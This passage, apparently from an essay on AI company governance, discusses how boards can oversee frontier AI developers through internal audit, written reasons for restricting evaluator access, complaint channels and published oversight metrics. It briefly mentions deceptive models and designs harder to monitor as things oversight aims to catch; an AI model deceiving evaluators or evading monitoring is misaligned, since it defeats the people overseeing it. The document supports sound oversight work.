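Private sessions with the head of alignment would help because they bypass the levels of management where bad news tends to get lost. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts risk management from other industries, warns that managers at each level have incentives to report good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. If three levels of managers each passed on 70% of the bad news they received, the directors would hear only about a third of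 it.

The head of alignment may also have something to hide, such as a faulty safeguard that her own team built. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that the executive in charge of the risk process not make the risky decisions. Few heads of alignment could meet that standard if they also designed the safeguards, so the directors need a source of information that depends on neither executive.

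#### Internal audit

In most large companies that source is internal audit, a team of employees who check how well the company manages its risks and report to the board. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes internal audit as the third line. Researchers and product managers are the first line, and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and legal specialists are the second, and advise and challenge the first. Internal audit checks both. Schuett argues that part-time directors need "an independent ally in the company" because they otherwise depend on what executives tell them.

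In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that internal auditors examine both a company's security and its compliance with its safety framework. The same team could therefore serve one committee or two. In the leak case, the auditors could check the logs to find out whether the security chief had treated the 60 employees as strictly as the four evaluators.

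The evidence for this system is thin. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. One study he cites on internal audit surveyed audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, which isn't the same as an actual decline. In the later article, he also acknowledges that senior managers can capture the auditors, that audits can delay releases, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

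Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company might work around the shortage by having a permanent head of audit hire outside specialists for technical work. They also find that audits of governance, such as how a safety committee works or who can override a release decision, cost less and go out of date more slowly than audits of models. A company could start with governance audits, although they would not reveal whether a model was deceptive.

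#### Written reasons and staff complaints

Anyone who refuses or ends an evaluator's access should have to give the committee a written explanation that sets out the evidence, the milder measures the company considered and the date the restriction will end. OpenAI has accepted a similar limit on redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's agreement, under which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". The same test would suit decisions about access.

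Written reasons would also give people under suspicion something specific to answer. Korbak and colleagues felt they had to deny publicly that they were the source of a news story about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. The company could keep its reasons from a suspect during an investigation, as long as the committee saw them immediately.

Staff need a complaint channel outside the security department's control, because that department also hunts for leakers. Schuett proposes internal audit as the contact point because it is independent of management but inside the company, which lets an employee describe a secret project without disclosing it to outsiders.

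Rules that protect a company's secrets can also prevent employees from warning embedded evaluators in confidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

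Finally, the company could adapt the nuclear rule by having security and alignment staff jointly review any security change that affects safety work. Before ending an evaluation, these staff would have to say which safety question the company could no longer answer without it.

### Costs and objections

The most serious objection is that consultation slows the response to an attack. If an evaluator's account were copying model weights, the security chief would have to suspend it within minutes, and should be free to do so. The suspension could then lapse after, say, 72 hours unless the committee confirmed it, and the release could be delayed by as much time as the evaluators lost. Executives eager to launch might press the security chief not to suspend anyone, to avoid the delay. The committee could reduce that pressure by waiving the delay when it had enough other evidence about the model.

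Small boards would struggle to staff separate committees. Two committees of three with a shared member need five directors, and a listed company also has to fill its audit, pay and nominating committees. The pool of qualified people is small too, since many alignment experts have worked for, advised or invested in an AI company and might not count as independent. An outside body would have to recruit from the same pool. For a board of six or seven, a joint committee with reserved time and its own paid advisers is probably the most practical choice.

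More overseers can also mean less responsibility. Schuett quotes critics of the three lines who complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Whatever the design, the company should name one committee or chair to make the final decision when time runs out.

Full-time staff may improve oversight more than another committee would. A few analysts who read incident reports every day would probably notice more than several additional directors with other jobs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had anyone dedicated to helping it oversee the company, although the California Attorney General had already secured terms that provide for such help. The commercial company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree.

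### What could outsiders check?

When Christiano joined the SSC, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders have almost no way to judge what a committee pays attention to. OpenAI's commercial arm must publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for it to cover how the SSC used its authority, what resources it had and how it learned of incidents.

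| Figure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting hours by subject | Whether alignment keeps its time during a security crisis | An hour of slides counts as much as an hour of hard questions |
| Attendance at each meeting | Whether the alignment experts were there for important decisions | Directors can attend without preparing |
| Recommendations that management rejected | Whether the committee asks for anything unwelcome | Zero may mean agreement or timid requests |
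| Access requests that the company refused | Whether security rules are blocking evaluators | Evaluators may stop asking for what they expect to be refused |

As well as totals, a company should report refused access requests by type and give the main reason for each. Otherwise, a company that approved 45 of 50 requests could advertise a 90% approval rate even if the five it refused were the only requests to interview staff or see training data. An attacker would learn very little from broad categories, and even less from meeting hours.

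Evaluators can help check the company's figures. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI published its own count of refusals, readers could compare it with the evaluators' accounts.
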